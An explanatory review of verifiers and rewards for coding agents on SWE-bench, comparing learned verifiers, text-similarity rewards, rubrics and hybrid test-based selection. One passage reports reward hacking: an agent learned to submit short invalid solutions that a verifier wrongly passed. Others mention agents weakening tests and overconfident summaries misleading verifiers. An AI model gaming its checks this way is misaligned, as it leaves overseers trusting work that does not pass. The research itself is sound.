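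Verifiers A and B differed in the same way. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and B's calibration error was about three times A's. Across repeated attempts at eight issues, A's scores for correct and incorrect patches were mostly far apart, while B's overlapped.

This shows that selection results alone are not enough to choose a verifier for training. We can't tell which of the other two measures matters, because A and B differed in both. Their training data also differed. A's came from several models and task collections, with two successes for every failure, while B's came from a single collection, with four failures for every success.

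Shum and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for calibration, claiming that a perfectly calibrated score would, on average, change the model in the same way as the true labels. This does not hold in general. A verifier that gave each of the five earlier patches a score of 0.4 would be perfectly calibrated, since two of the five are correct. But training subtracts the average score from each score, which would leave zero for every patch, so the model would learn nothing. A verifier whose scores were all too high by the same amount would be poorly calibrated, but subtracting the average would remove the excess. This kind of training therefore depends more on ordering the attempts at one issue correctly than on calibration alone. Calibration matters more when a system needs a fixed threshold for accepting patches.

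Their AUC is also limited because it pools patches from all 500 tasks. A verifier could get a good AUC partly by recognising easy issues, on which most patches pass. That would not help it choose between two patches for the same issue, which is what selection requires.

### What made the scores more reliable

Shum and colleagues then varied the training data to see what makes a good verifier. Verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 records sometimes made worse selections as the number of candidates grew. A larger pool is more likely to contain an unfamiliar wrong patch that mistakenly gets a very high score, and one such patch is enough to make the selection wrong. Selection improved up to about 25,000 records and only slightly after that. Calibration improved much more, with the expected calibration error falling from 0.481 with 500 records to about a seventh of that with 100,000.

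They also changed the ratio of successful to failed records while keeping the total fixed. These are the results on patches from Qwen3-Coder-Max, a coding model that resolved 67.0% of the tasks in one attempt:

| Successes to failures | AUC | Expected calibration error | Best@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
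| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

The ratio had little effect on selection, and the best result came from the 1:4 verifier, despite its poor calibration. The ratio had a large effect on calibration, probably because the verifier learns from its training data how common success is. At 1:8, only one record in nine is a success, so the verifier's scores will tend to be far too low for a model that succeeds two times in three. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the calibration error was smaller at 1:4 than at 1:2. If the explanation is mostly right, the 2:1 ratio that Shum and colleagues adopted suits agents that usually succeed and would produce scores that are too high for an agent that usually fails.

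The verifier also picked better patches when it could take in more text at once. With a limit of 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), it could score only 12.5% of the records from this evaluation because the rest were too long, and its picks resolved 67.4% of the tasks, hardly better than a single attempt. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, it could score every record, and its picks resolved 74.4%. Earlier verifiers, including the one from SWE-Gym, had the shorter limit, so they would do badly on long records even if they judged short ones well.

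The final verifier, SWE-RM, was trained on about 100,000 records covering some 170 repositories. Choosing among 32 candidates per task, it raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks resolved from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash, a smaller model, and from 67.0% to 74.6% for Qwen3-Coder-Max. On the same patches from Qwen3-Coder-Max, SWE-Gym's verifier had an AUC of 0.752, close to SWE-RM's 0.768, but its picks resolved only 65.4% of the tasks. Verifiers with nearly equal AUC can therefore differ greatly in how well they select patches, and A and B selected equally well despite their different AUC.

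### Adding the verifier's score to a test-based reward

Shum and colleagues also used SWE-RM to train a coding model with 30 billion parameters. They compared rewards from tests alone, from the verifier alone, and from both together. With s as the verifier's score, the combined reward was:

- 1 + s if the patch passed the tests
- s if the agent finished but the patch failed
- −0.5 + s if the agent did not finish

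Since s lies between 0 and 1, a failing patch never gets a higher reward than a passing one. The verifier only affects how attempts with the same test result rank against each other. This is useful when every attempt at an issue fails, because tests alone would give them all the same reward and the model being trained would learn nothing from them. But the verifier cannot correct the tests when a wrong patch passes and a correct one fails, because the wrong patch still gets at least as much reward.

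The model trained with the combined reward resolved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt, compared with 51.8% for the model trained with tests alone. The gap is 15 tasks out of 500, and some of that difference could be chance. The combined reward also scored 1.5 to 2.5 points higher on four other benchmarks, which makes a real benefit more likely. Training with SWE-RM alone improved the model faster at first but ended with a lower score than the combined reward.

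Shum and colleagues also trained a model with a weaker verifier, which had learned from only 5,000 records. They say this verifier selected patches about as well as SWE-RM, but it had a lower AUC and worse calibration. The model trained with it scored 8 to 15 points lower on the four other benchmarks than the model trained with tests alone.

### Scoring the patch without the issue

Later verifiers differ from the standard recipe mainly in what the model receives and what it has to write. *BOOSTAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward model only the lines that the patch adds and removes, with a little surrounding code. It leaves out the issue and the agent's record to stop the model from giving high scores to any patch for an easy issue. This also keeps the model from seeing any confident summary in the record.

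However, a model that sees only the patch cannot tell what the user wanted. Changing `count > limit` to `count >= limit` is correct for the rate-limiter issue. If the user had wanted a different rule for when to block clients, the same change might be wrong, but the model would have to give it the same score. At best, such a model can learn what working patches generally look like.

BoostAPR's reward model also learns from more than whether a patch passes its tests. Li and colleagues give each training patch a target value that combines whether it applies to the code, what share of the tests it passes and a penalty for large edits. They train the model to predict this value and to score the better of two patches higher.

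A second model divides the reward among the edited regions of the patch. For example, if a patch earns 0.8 and the model gives its two edited regions weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the regions receive 0.6 and 0.2. To train this model, Li and colleagues used the error messages from failed tests to find which edited lines were involved in the failure. This worked for 62% of the failing examples, and they used cruder rules for the rest. In a patch that passes, every edited region counts as good, even if some edits were unnecessary.

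After all the training, their model resolved 40.7% of SWE-bench Verified, 22.9 points more than the model they started from. The training also included imitating successful solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so this gain doesn't measure the effect of the reward models alone. Li and colleagues attribute most of the accuracy gained from reinforcement learning to the reward model that scores the whole patch.

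### Comparing patches in small groups

In *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) also left out the agent's record, but kept the issue and added other candidate patches. They wanted a verifier that works for any agent and for the many projects with few tests. In their survey of popular Python projects, only 28% of otherwise suitable pull requests included test changes.

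Xu and colleagues' verifier, R4P, receives an issue and four candidate patches. It writes out its reasoning and then lists the patches it classifies as correct, which can be all of them or none. They trained it by reinforcement learning, and the reward was the share of its four verdicts that agreed with the tests. Judging four patches together makes lucky guesses less of a problem, because random guessing gets one verdict right half the time but all four right only one time in sixteen.

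The other patches also provide information about the code. If one patch reads a dictionary entry directly and another supplies a default for when the entry is missing, the difference suggests that the first patch may not handle a missing entry. When patches edit different files, the verifier sees code in each patch that the others don't include. Xu and colleagues found that models judging one patch at a time approved too many wrong ones, and that judging patches in groups reduced these false acceptances.

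R4P was tested on 1,340 patches from four agents, about half of them correct. Its base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, was right on 55.9% of the patches when judging them one at a time and 61.9% in groups of four. Training raised the accuracy in groups to 72.2%. GPT-5, given the same groups, reached 76.2% without special training. R4P was most accurate when the patches in a group were either very similar or very different, and it tended to do worse on short patches. Since its verdict depends on the whole group, it could in principle accept a patch in one group and reject the same patch in another.

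Xu and colleagues use R4P in two rounds to choose among 16 candidate patches. R4P first judges the patches in groups of four and removes those it classifies as wrong. It then picks the remaining patch it rates most likely to be correct. For a simple agent that cannot run code, this raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks resolved from 26.2% to 32.8%. The agent had been trained with R4P's verdicts as rewards instead of test results.

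Tournament methods split the candidates into small groups, have a model choose the best in each, and repeat with the winners until one is left. With 16 candidates in groups of four, this takes five comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 120. But one mistake can eliminate a correct patch. If only one of the 16 is correct and the model picks it 80% of the time in each round, that patch wins the tournament 64% of the time. A tournament also produces a winner when every candidate is wrong, so its result doesn't help in deciding whether to submit anything. R4P's first round, by contrast, can reject the whole group.

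Another approach has a model write a checklist for the issue and grade each patch against it.

### Predicting the test report

Sun, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-World*, replaced the single YES or NO with a prediction of what the tests would print. Their verifier reasons about how the patched code would behave, writes a test report, and then gives a verdict of pass or fail. They trained it on reports from real test runs. For examples of the reasoning, they gave a stronger model the real result and had it write steps leading to that result without mentioning the result in advance.

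In a comparison with 4,000 training examples, the reasoning raised the accuracy of the verdicts from 57.8% to 71.2%. Sun and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an agent with a verifier that skipped the reasoning. After about 20 training steps, the agent's work records suddenly became much shorter because it had learned to submit short, invalid solutions that the verifier wrongly passed. Training remained stable with the reasoning verifier.

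To select a patch, the system averages three verdicts on each candidate. With eight candidates per task, this raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks resolved from 55.0% to 68.2%. On the same candidates, the R2E-Gym verifier reached 59.4%, and a similar one from the OpenHands project reached 59.6%.

This comparison is unfair, though, because the verifier, as Sun and colleagues describe it, receives the reference patch and the code of the hidden tests, while the other two verifiers receive neither. The 68.2% therefore shows how well a model can predict the outcome of known tests, and isn't directly comparable with results from selectors that work without them. Even with this information, the version used for selection judged only 75.4% of patches correctly, and about 22% of the patches it passed failed the tests.

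## What does string similarity to a known patch measure?

The verifier in SWE-World reads the reference patch before it predicts the test results. A simpler scorer only measures how closely a candidate's text resembles the reference patch, so it needs neither a working copy of the project nor a trained model. But it can't score patches for an issue that nobody has fixed yet, and patches with similar text can behave differently.

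### The reward in SWE-RL

SWE-RL, which Wei and colleagues released in February 2025, uses this kind of score as a training reward. The training tasks come from past pull requests. The model receives an issue and the code, reasons about the problem, and writes its edits as pairs of text blocks. Each pair gives the old code to search for and the new code to put in its place. The reward is:

- −1 if the answer is not in the required format
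- otherwise, the similarity between the model's change and the reference patch, from 0 to 1

The reward ignores the model's reasoning. In an example that Wei and colleagues published with their code, the reference patch adds type hints to the first line of a function called `sort_list`. The model's answer contains some thoughts followed by the same edit, and it earns exactly 1.0. (They warn that they have reworked the public code heavily, so it may differ from the version they trained with.)

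The similarity comes from SequenceMatcher, a tool in Python's standard library for comparing two sequences, such as two strings of characters. It works in three steps:

1. Find the longest run of characters that appears in both texts.
2. Do the same with the text to the left of that run and the text to its right, and continue until nothing more matches.
3. Add up the lengths of all the matched runs to get M, and return 2M/T, where T is the total number of characters in both texts.

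Identical texts score 1, and texts with no characters in common score 0. According to its documentation, *difflib.SequenceMatcher* tends to find matches that "look right" to people rather than the smallest set of edits between two texts.

### Scoring the rate-limiter patches by their text

In the rate-limiter example, the developers' fix, `return count >= limit`, and candidate B, `return count == limit`, each have 21 characters, so T is 42. The longest run they share is "return count ", which is 13 characters including the space at the end. To its right, ">= limit" and "== limit" share "= limit", another 7 characters, so M is 20. B therefore scores 40/42, or 0.95.

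Candidate A, `return count > limit - 1`, has 24 characters. It shares "return count >" (14 characters) and " limit" (6) with the reference, so M is again 20. But T is now 45, so A scores 40/45, or 0.89. The correct candidate scores lower than the wrong one because its "- 1" makes it longer.

Other versions of the line show how little the score has to do with behaviour:

| Line | Correct? | M | T | Score |
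|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return count > limit` (faulty code) | no | 20 | 41 | 0.98 |
| `return count == limit` (candidate B) | no | 20 | 42 | 0.95 |
| `return count > limit - 1` (candidate A) | yes | 20 | 45 | 0.89 |
| `return count >= limit # block at the limit` | yes | 21 | 63 | 0.67 |
| `return limit <= count` | yes | 12 | 42 | 0.57 |
| `return True` | no | 8 | 32 | 0.50 |

The faulty line scores highest because the fix adds only one character to it. The developers' own fix with a comment after it scores 0.67. Swapping the two sides of the comparison doesn't change what the code does, but it lowers the score to 0.57. Once SequenceMatcher has matched "count" in both lines, it can't match "limit", which comes after "count" in one line and before it in the other. The swapped line is correct but scores only slightly higher than `return True`, which blocks every client.

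SWE-RL compares whole changes rather than single lines. If each patch consists of the old line marked with a minus sign and the new line marked with a plus sign, B scores 0.977 and A scores 0.945. The gap is about half as large as for the single lines, and each unchanged line included in both patches would narrow it further. An empty patch would score 0 because it has no text to match, so a model could not score 0.98 by leaving the bug unfixed.

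Some reinforcement learning methods divide the similarity scores for one issue by their spread. If all the attempts look much like the reference patch, small differences in wording can then have a large effect on what the model learns.

### What the model learned from this reward

The reward works despite these errors because most attempts at an issue are not near misses like A and B. Many edit the wrong function or misunderstand the problem. An attempt that edits the right lines and uses the right variables will usually share more text with the reference patch than one that does neither, so the score can reward progress long before the model writes a working patch.

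To test the value of this partial credit, Wei and colleagues trained a second version of the model with a stricter reward, which gave 1 for an exact match with the reference patch and 0 for any other change. This version's average reward was still about zero at the end of training, so it had little to learn from. They explain that real patches vary too much for a model to match them exactly very often.

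Public benchmark results support this explanation. In a blog post, SWE-bench (2025) compared patches submitted for SWE-bench Verified with the reference patches. The comparison ignored comments and any extra files the submitted patch edited, and counted a match if the patch contained every edited block of the reference patch word for word. On average, 6.7% of a system's patches matched, or about 34 out of 500, and no system exceeded 13% apart from one outlier. A system that resolves half the issues but matches 13% of the reference patches must resolve most of those issues with different code.

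The outlying submission appeared to match 78.7% of the reference patches, far more than it resolved. Its file also contained predictions for more than 1,700 tasks outside the benchmark, many of them apparently copies of the reference patches. On the benchmark's own 500 tasks, it matched 3.2%. The maintainers now plan to question any submission that matches more than 20%, so very high similarity on a public benchmark can be a reason for suspicion.

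To measure patch writing alone, Wei and colleagues gave each model the files that needed editing and ran no tests to select among its answers. These are the results on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Answers in the correct format | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, one answer | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, majority vote of 20 answers | 44.6% | 16.6% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 96.2% | 29.6% |
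| After training with the exact-match reward | 94.2% | 29.0% |
| After training with the similarity reward (SWE-RL) | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate worked solutions, which here included synthetic reasoning.

The rise from 5.4% to 34.8% overstates what similarity contributed. The original model's answers were unusable on about seven issues in eight because of their format, and the penalty of −1 is enough to teach the format. The exact-match reward had the same penalty and almost never gave a positive score, yet the model trained with it resolved 29.0%. The partial credit is therefore probably responsible for the remaining 5.8 points, or 29 issues out of 500. That gain is useful, but some of it could be chance because each figure comes from one trained model answering once per issue.

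The model also improved on tasks it had not trained on, which suggests that it learned more than how to imitate the wording of patches. On the CRUXEval benchmark, its accuracy at inferring a short program's input from its output rose from 60.5% to 71.6%. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming exercises, its score rose from 76.2% to 79.9%, while the fine-tuned model's score fell to 73.2%. Some other gains are less impressive. On a set of mathematics problems, the score rose from 63.2% to 73.7%, but the original model already reached 70.9% under a more lenient rule for answer formatting.

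SWE-RL's best-known result, solving 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, depends on generating 500 patches per issue and choosing among them with tests, as well as on the similarity reward, so it does not measure the effect of the reward alone.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may keep the model from exploring other solutions that would work equally well. In the rate-limiter example, if one attempt uses `count >= limit` and another uses `limit <= count`, both fix the bug, but training would make the first more likely and the second less likely. On a single issue, this only narrows the model's style. The problem is more serious when the correct alternative scores below a wrong patch, because training then favours the wrong one.

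### Metrics that compare more than characters

Researchers used text-overlap scores for code long before SWE-RL. One of the most common, *BLEU*, comes from machine translation and measures the share of a candidate's words and short word sequences that also appear in a reference. In 2021, OpenAI's paper on Codex, an early code-writing model, reported that BLEU is a poor indicator of whether code works correctly, with wrong programs often scoring higher than correct ones.

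Like SequenceMatcher, BLEU scores the wrong rate limiter patch, candidate B, above candidate A. If each name and symbol counts as a word, the reference has four words: `return`, `count`, `>=` and `limit`. Three of B's four words appear in the reference, compared with three of A's six. One of B's three pairs of neighbouring words appears there, compared with one of A's five.

Later metrics compare the structure of the code as well. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) describes SeCuRepair, a system that trains a model to fix security flaws. Its reward combines BLEU with two other kinds of comparison. One uses the *syntax tree*, which represents a program as nested parts, so that a comparison contains an operator and the two values it compares. The other uses graphs of the order in which statements can run and of which values depend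 on which others. The tree score is:

- tree similarity = subtrees that appear in both patches / subtrees in the reference patch

The tree comparison ignores spacing and comments, so the fix with a comment after it would no longer lose points. But it does not separate A from B. Each shares only the names `count` and `limit` with the reference, because the operator is different and so is every larger part that contains it. The swapped version, `limit <= count`, ties with them for the same reason. The graphs are little help either, since every version is a single return statement whose result depends on the same two variables. The formula also divides by the size of the reference patch alone, so a candidate that contains the reference fix and a harmful extra line could get a full tree score.

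SeCuRepair's reward reflects how hard security fixes are to test. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) point out that reliable tests for security flaws are often missing or weak, so similarity may be the main signal available. The reward must also be quick to compute because training needs an immediate score for every attempt, and calculating exactly how many edits separate two graphs takes too long.

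A language model can instead judge whether the two patches mean the same thing. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training general reasoning models, compared this *semantic* similarity with the kind of text similarity used in SWE-RL. Both rewards improved code repair, but the semantic one improved it more. That would make sense if the judge can recognise that `count > limit - 1` and `count >= limit` are equivalent for integers. However, the semantic score depends on a model that can make mistakes, whereas SequenceMatcher always gives the same two texts the same score.

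The experiment also found that text similarity tends to be unreliable below 0.5. Adjusting the reward to deal with this helped when the score came from text, but not when it came from the semantic judge. A likely reason is that a low text score can have very different causes. The candidate may edit the wrong file, or it may fix the issue in another way, and any two pieces of Python code will share some characters by chance. A difference between 0.2 and 0.3 may therefore have almost no bearing on which patch is closer to working. High scores can also rank patches wrongly, as with A and B, where the worse patch scored 0.95 and the better one 0.89. Text similarity is probably most useful for distinguishing patches that make roughly the same edit as the developers from those that do something else.

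### Comparing a patch with other candidates or with another model's patch

The same calculation can serve as a selector at run time if the system compares each candidate with something other than the reference patch.

One option is to submit the candidate that most resembles the others, or the one that appears most often. This is a form of *self-consistency*, which assumes, as CodeT does, that wrong answers rarely agree. It needs no answer from the developers. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, a majority vote over 20 answers raised the original Llama model's score from 5.4% to 16.6%. However, the system removed badly formatted answers before the vote. The model usually got the format wrong, so this step alone could account for much of the gain.

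Such a vote is weaker when it compares text instead of behaviour. Suppose a model writes five patches for the rate limiter. Two are copies of B, and the other three are `count > limit - 1`, `limit <= count` and `not count < limit`, which are all correct. A vote for the most common text chooses B by two votes to one. CodeT, which groups programs by the tests they pass, would put the three correct patches together and separate them from B, provided that the tests include a count above the limit. A correct patch can usually be written in several ways, so counting identical texts can split the support for the right behaviour. Neither method helps when most of the patches share the same misreading of the issue.

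Another option is to have a different model write a patch and select the candidate most similar to it. That patch is a guess at the reference patch, so the result depends on how good the guess is. If the other model writes `count == limit`, candidate B gets a perfect score and the developers' fix gets 0.95. The system could also submit the other model's patch directly. Choosing the nearest candidate does better than that only when the other model's patch is wrong and the candidate nearest to it is correct.

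These three uses of similarity rest on different assumptions, so evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. SWE-RL used similarity only in training, and measured it against the patch that the project's developers had merged. Its results don't show that similarity to other candidates or to another model's patch is a good way to select patches.

### Combining similarity with test results

When tests are available, a training reward can combine them with similarity. Masud and colleagues describe PPO-Coder, a 2023 system that rewards a program for passing its tests and for resembling a reference solution in its syntax tree and data flow. This serves the same purpose as partial credit in SWE-RL.

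For repository issues, the survey recommends basing the reward on tests wherever they exist and using similarity only as an addition. But some ways of adding similarity can make the reward worse than weak tests alone. Suppose a patch earns 1 for passing the tests plus its similarity to the reference, and the rate limiter's tests check only counts of 2 and 5 with a limit of 5. Candidates A and B both pass, so with tests alone they would get the same reward and training would not favour either. With similarity added, A gets 1.89 and B, the wrong patch, gets 1.95.

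A safer rule would give every passing patch a reward of 1 and use similarity only to rank the patches that fail, with a maximum below 1. A and B would then tie again, while a failed attempt could still earn partial credit. Some systems instead apply other signals only to code that passes the tests. Masud and colleagues mention one that scores the quality of a model's reasoning this way, so that good reasoning can't make up for wrong code. This order suits a secondary goal such as clear reasoning, but using it for similarity would bring back the preference for B and give no help on issues where every attempt fails.

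A model can also learn from those issues without similarity scores. *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a model called Code World Model, describes a training set of about 12,600 issues, including 5,700 that the model had failed to solve in at least 32 attempts each. For these, Meta added the hidden test to the prompt as a hint, which raised the success rate from zero to about 30%. It later removed the hints so that the model had to work from the issue description. The hints give the model some successes to learn from, each of which has passed real tests, but the method works only for issues that come with tests and an environment to run them in.

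The experiments on SWE-RL and *Nemotron-Cascade* compared similarity rewards only with each other, not with a reward from tests, so they can't show how much accuracy a model loses by training on similarity instead. A direct comparison would train the same starting model on the same issues, once with each reward. But the main advantage of similarity is that it can also use the many pull requests without tests or a working environment. A second comparison would have to let the similarity reward use those as well, to see whether more data makes up for a less accurate score.

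## Which scorer picks best from the same candidates, and do combinations help?

Selectors are easier to compare than training rewards because they can all score the same stored patches, while a fair comparison of rewards takes a separate training run for each. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, published in January 2026 by a team at the AI data company Scale AI, compares five selectors on the same patches. Two open models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, wrote 16 patches apiece for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the selectors chose among them. One of the five is the team's own proposal, a checklist (or *rubric*) that a model writes after inspecting the repository.

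### Writing and grading a rubric

Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the rubric, working as an agent. It receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and it can search the repository, read files and run commands for up to 30 turns. It has no access to the hidden tests, the reference patch or the project's history. It then submits a list of short yes/no items in four groups:

- file changes (4 to 8 items), on whether the edits are small, in the right place and sufficient
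- agreement with the issue (3 to 6 items), on whether the patch does what the issue asks
- integrity (3 to 6 items), on whether the patch avoids weakening tests or rewriting unrelated code
- runtime behaviour (3 to 6 items), on whether the code would work as intended when it runs

Each item has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (must have). GPT-5 then reads the issue, the rubric and a candidate patch, and marks each item 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if it doesn't. No code runs at this stage. The score is the share of the total weight that the patch earns:

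- score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of the weights

For the rate-limiter issue, a shortened rubric might look like this. Candidate A (`count > limit - 1`) is correct and candidate B (`count == limit`) is wrong.

| Item | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks a client whose count equals the limit | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Still blocks a client whose count is above the limit | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Still allows a client whose count is below the limit | 3 | 1 | 1 |
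| Leaves the existing tests unchanged | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Edits only the comparison | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A scores 12/12 = 1 and B scores 9/12 = 0.75, so the system submits A. B scores high even though it lets through clients above the limit, because it passes every other item. This is harmless while A is in the pool, since only the ranking matters, but a system that accepted every patch scoring above 0.7 would accept B.

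Rubric items can be wrong in the same ways as generated tests. If Sonnet misread the issue and wrote "blocks only when the count equals the limit" as the second item, B would score 1 and A 0.75. An item such as "uses the `>=` operator" would lower A's score for a harmless difference in style.

Rubric items become more specific when the model inspects the repository. For one parser issue, a rubric based on the issue alone required changes to "code paths handling relational operators". After reading the code, the model instead named the class to change and the method to add. GPT-5 can easily check whether a patch adds a named method, but a correct patch that solves the problem another way would fail the item.

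### Five scorers on the same patches

The other four scorers follow ideas from the earlier sections:

- Self-consistency picks the patch whose text is, on average, most similar to the other 15.
- For generated tests, Sonnet explores the repository and writes a test file, and the system runs it on every candidate.
- For patch similarity, Sonnet writes its own patch, and GPT-5 rates from 1 to 5 how well each candidate matches it. The rating is about what the code does, so this differs from comparing text.
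- The patch classifier is GPT-5 with a prompt that asks it to score a patch's correctness from 0 to 1.

The table gives each scorer's Best@16 in per cent and the share of the possible improvement it achieved, which is its gain over a random pick divided by the gap between a random pick and Pass@16.

| Scorer | Qwen3-32B | Share of gap | Qwen3-Coder | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 22.6 | 0 | 39.6 | 0 |
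| Self-consistency | 33.2 | 37 | 47.6 | 31 |
| Generated tests | 33.6 | 38 | 49.0 | 36 |
| Similarity to a model-written patch | 35.0 | 43 | 49.6 | 38 |
| Patch classifier | 37.1 | 50 | 50.2 | 41 |
| Rubrics | 40.6 | 63 | 54.2 | 56 |
| Perfect selector (Pass@16) | 51.4 | 100 | 65.6 | 100 |

Rubrics did best on both sets of patches, beating the classifier by 3.5 and 4.0 points, or about 18 and 20 tasks. On 57 tasks, choosing by rubric score still gave a failing patch when Qwen3-Coder had written at least one that passed. Self-consistency did surprisingly well for a method that only compares text, achieving about a third of the possible gain.

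The reported uncertainty for the rubrics' 54.2% is about 2.2 points either way, so their lead over the classifier is probably real, but the gaps of a point or two between the other scorers could easily be chance. The order is the same for both models, which is some reassurance, but it is weaker evidence than two separate experiments would be because both used the same tasks and probably the same tests, patches and rubrics from Sonnet.

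Much of the rubrics' advantage on the weaker model's patches comes from reading the repository. When Sonnet wrote rubrics from the issue alone, Best@16 on those patches fell by 4.0 points to 36.6%, slightly below the classifier's score. On Qwen3-Coder's patches, it fell by 1.4 points to 52.8%, still above the classifier's score. Breaking the judgement into separate items may therefore help even without the repository.

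Rubrics also need a strong model to write them. On Qwen3-Coder's patches, rubrics from Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all led to a Best@16 of about 54%. Rubrics from Qwen3-Coder itself reached about 45% and those from Qwen3-32B about 43%, both worse than self-consistency. Qwen3-32B's result was low partly because it produced a usable rubric file for only 74.6% of the tasks.

The choice of grader mattered less. Best@16 was 52.6% with GPT-5-mini as the grader and 55.0% with GPT-5 at its highest reasoning effort. When GPT-5 graded the same items five times, its marks all agreed on 98% of Sonnet's items and 91% of Qwen3-32B's.

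### Limits of the comparison

The team that ran the comparison also designed the winning method, and it didn't test the strongest available versions of the other scorers. Its classifier is a general model with a prompt and sees only the issue and the patch, whereas the verifiers from SWE-Gym and SWE-RM were trained on thousands of labelled attempts. In R2E-Gym, adding the agent's work record raised a trained verifier's Best@26 by 5.2 points. The Scale AI team sensibly withheld the record from every scorer so that an agent's confident account of its work couldn't influence the result. The experiment therefore can't show whether rubrics would beat a trained verifier with the full record.

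The test-based scorer runs only Sonnet's test file, while R2E-Gym also removes patches that break the project's existing tests. The similarity scorer improved from 35.0% to 36.6% on Qwen3-32B's patches when Sonnet had 50 turns instead of 30 to write its own patch.

The team trained one version of Qwen3-32B to write rubrics, using 2,000 of Sonnet's records, and another to answer YES or NO, using 4,696 patches with test results. The rubric writer led to much better selections than the YES-or-NO version. But if GPT-5 graded its rubrics, as in the main experiment, only the rubric writer had GPT-5's help.

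Anyone who can pay Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write a rubric can also pay it to write the patch, and it is a stronger coding model than either Qwen model. The results would therefore matter more in practice if rubrics also helped choose among patches from models as strong as the one writing the rubrics.

### Patches that pass the tests but score low on the rubric

Rubric scores mostly agree with the hidden tests, which the experiment uses as its standard. Patches from Qwen3-32B that pass the tests typically score between 0.85 and 1, while failing patches often score around 0.4 or 0.5. The AUC is 0.886, though easy issues may inflate it, as with SWE-RM's AUC.

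The hidden tests and Sonnet's rubric gave conflicting results on some patches, including one for matplotlib, a plotting library. Saving a figure with an inset (a small plot inside a larger one) crashed when the user asked for tight margins. Qwen3-32B's patch stopped the crash by reporting a size of zero for the inset whenever the information needed to measure it was missing. The patch passed the hidden tests, but the layout then ignores the inset, so it is no longer placed correctly in the saved figure. Sonnet's rubric contained an item on preserving the inset's position and size, and the patch got a low score.

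To check how often low scores have good reasons like this, the team had GPT-5 review the rubric judgements on 100 tasks, guided by the reference patches and hidden tests. Among patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7, GPT-5 called 54% of the objections substantive and 46% of little use. The substantive ones mostly concerned patches that missed the root cause or left edge cases unhandled. The others included rubric items that required one particular fix, repeated another item or contradicted the issue. One rubric for Django, a web framework, required all changes to be between lines 1218 and 1230 of a single file. When the tests and the rubric agreed about a patch, GPT-5 called 78% of the judgements substantive.

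GPT-5 had done the original grading, so in this audit it was partly reviewing its own work. A review by experienced developers would be more convincing. The 54% is a rate of objections, so it doesn't mean 54% of these patches are wrong.

The reference patches also show how strict the rubrics are. Developers merged these fixes, so they should get close to full marks under a good rubric. They averaged 0.82 under Sonnet's rubrics and 0.67 under Qwen3-32B's, and repeatedly lost points on items about where to make the edits. Such items do little harm to selection if every candidate fails them, because all the scores then fall by the same amount. They would do more harm in a system that rejects every patch below a fixed score.

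### Combining tests with a learned verifier

Tests and learned verifiers make different kinds of mistakes, so a system might do better by using both. R2E-Gym's *hybrid verifier* first keeps the n candidates with the highest scores from the learned verifier and removes the rest. It then gives each remaining candidate a score:

- hybrid score = number of generated tests passed + the learned verifier's score

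A candidate patch gets no credit for generated tests if another candidate breaks fewer regression tests. Jain and colleagues apply this rule after narrowing the pool to n candidates. If they applied it before, the narrowing might remove the patch with the best regression result, leaving only patches that score zero on the generated tests.

The verifier's score lies between 0 and 1, so it can break a tie in the tests but can't make up for failing one more test than another patch. For example, suppose n is 3 and all four of these patches pass the regression tests:

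| Patch | Correct? | Verifier's score | Generated tests passed | Hybrid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.8 | 7 | 7.8 |
| 2 | no | 0.9 | 6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | no | 0.6 | 7 | 7.6 |
| 4 | no | 0.2 | 8 | removed |

The verifier alone would choose patch 2, perhaps because the agent's record ends with a confident summary. The tests alone would choose patch 4, which might pass a toxic test that patch 1 fails. The hybrid removes patch 4, ranks patch 2 lower because it passes fewer tests, and uses the verifier to choose patch 1 over patch 3.

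Jain and colleagues selected from 26 candidate patches per task. Using the tests alone raised the share of tasks resolved from 34.4% to 43.7%, using the verifier alone raised it to 42.8%, and combining them raised it to 51.0%. A perfect selector would have reached 64.4%. The combination's gain of 16.6 points is almost the sum of the two separate gains (17.7), so the tests and the verifier must help mostly on different tasks.

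Tests and the verifier can each make up for some of the other's failures. The verifier's finer scores can separate patches that tie on the tests, and a confident summary that misleads the verifier doesn't affect the test results.

The errors would not offset each other if they had the same cause. If the agent and the test writer misread the rate-limiter issue in the same way, candidate B would pass the generated tests, and its work record would show successful checks of the same mistaken behaviour. This is a risk in R2E-Gym because the model that writes the patches and the model that writes the tests both learned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's records.

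Jain and colleagues also measured what each part of the hybrid contributes:

| Version | Best@26 |
|---|---|
| Learned verifier alone | 42.8% |
| Learned verifier and regression tests, no generated tests | 47.4% |
| Full hybrid, with tests from Agentless instead | 48.8% |
| Full hybrid, without the cut to n candidates | 49.8% |
| Full hybrid | 51.0% |

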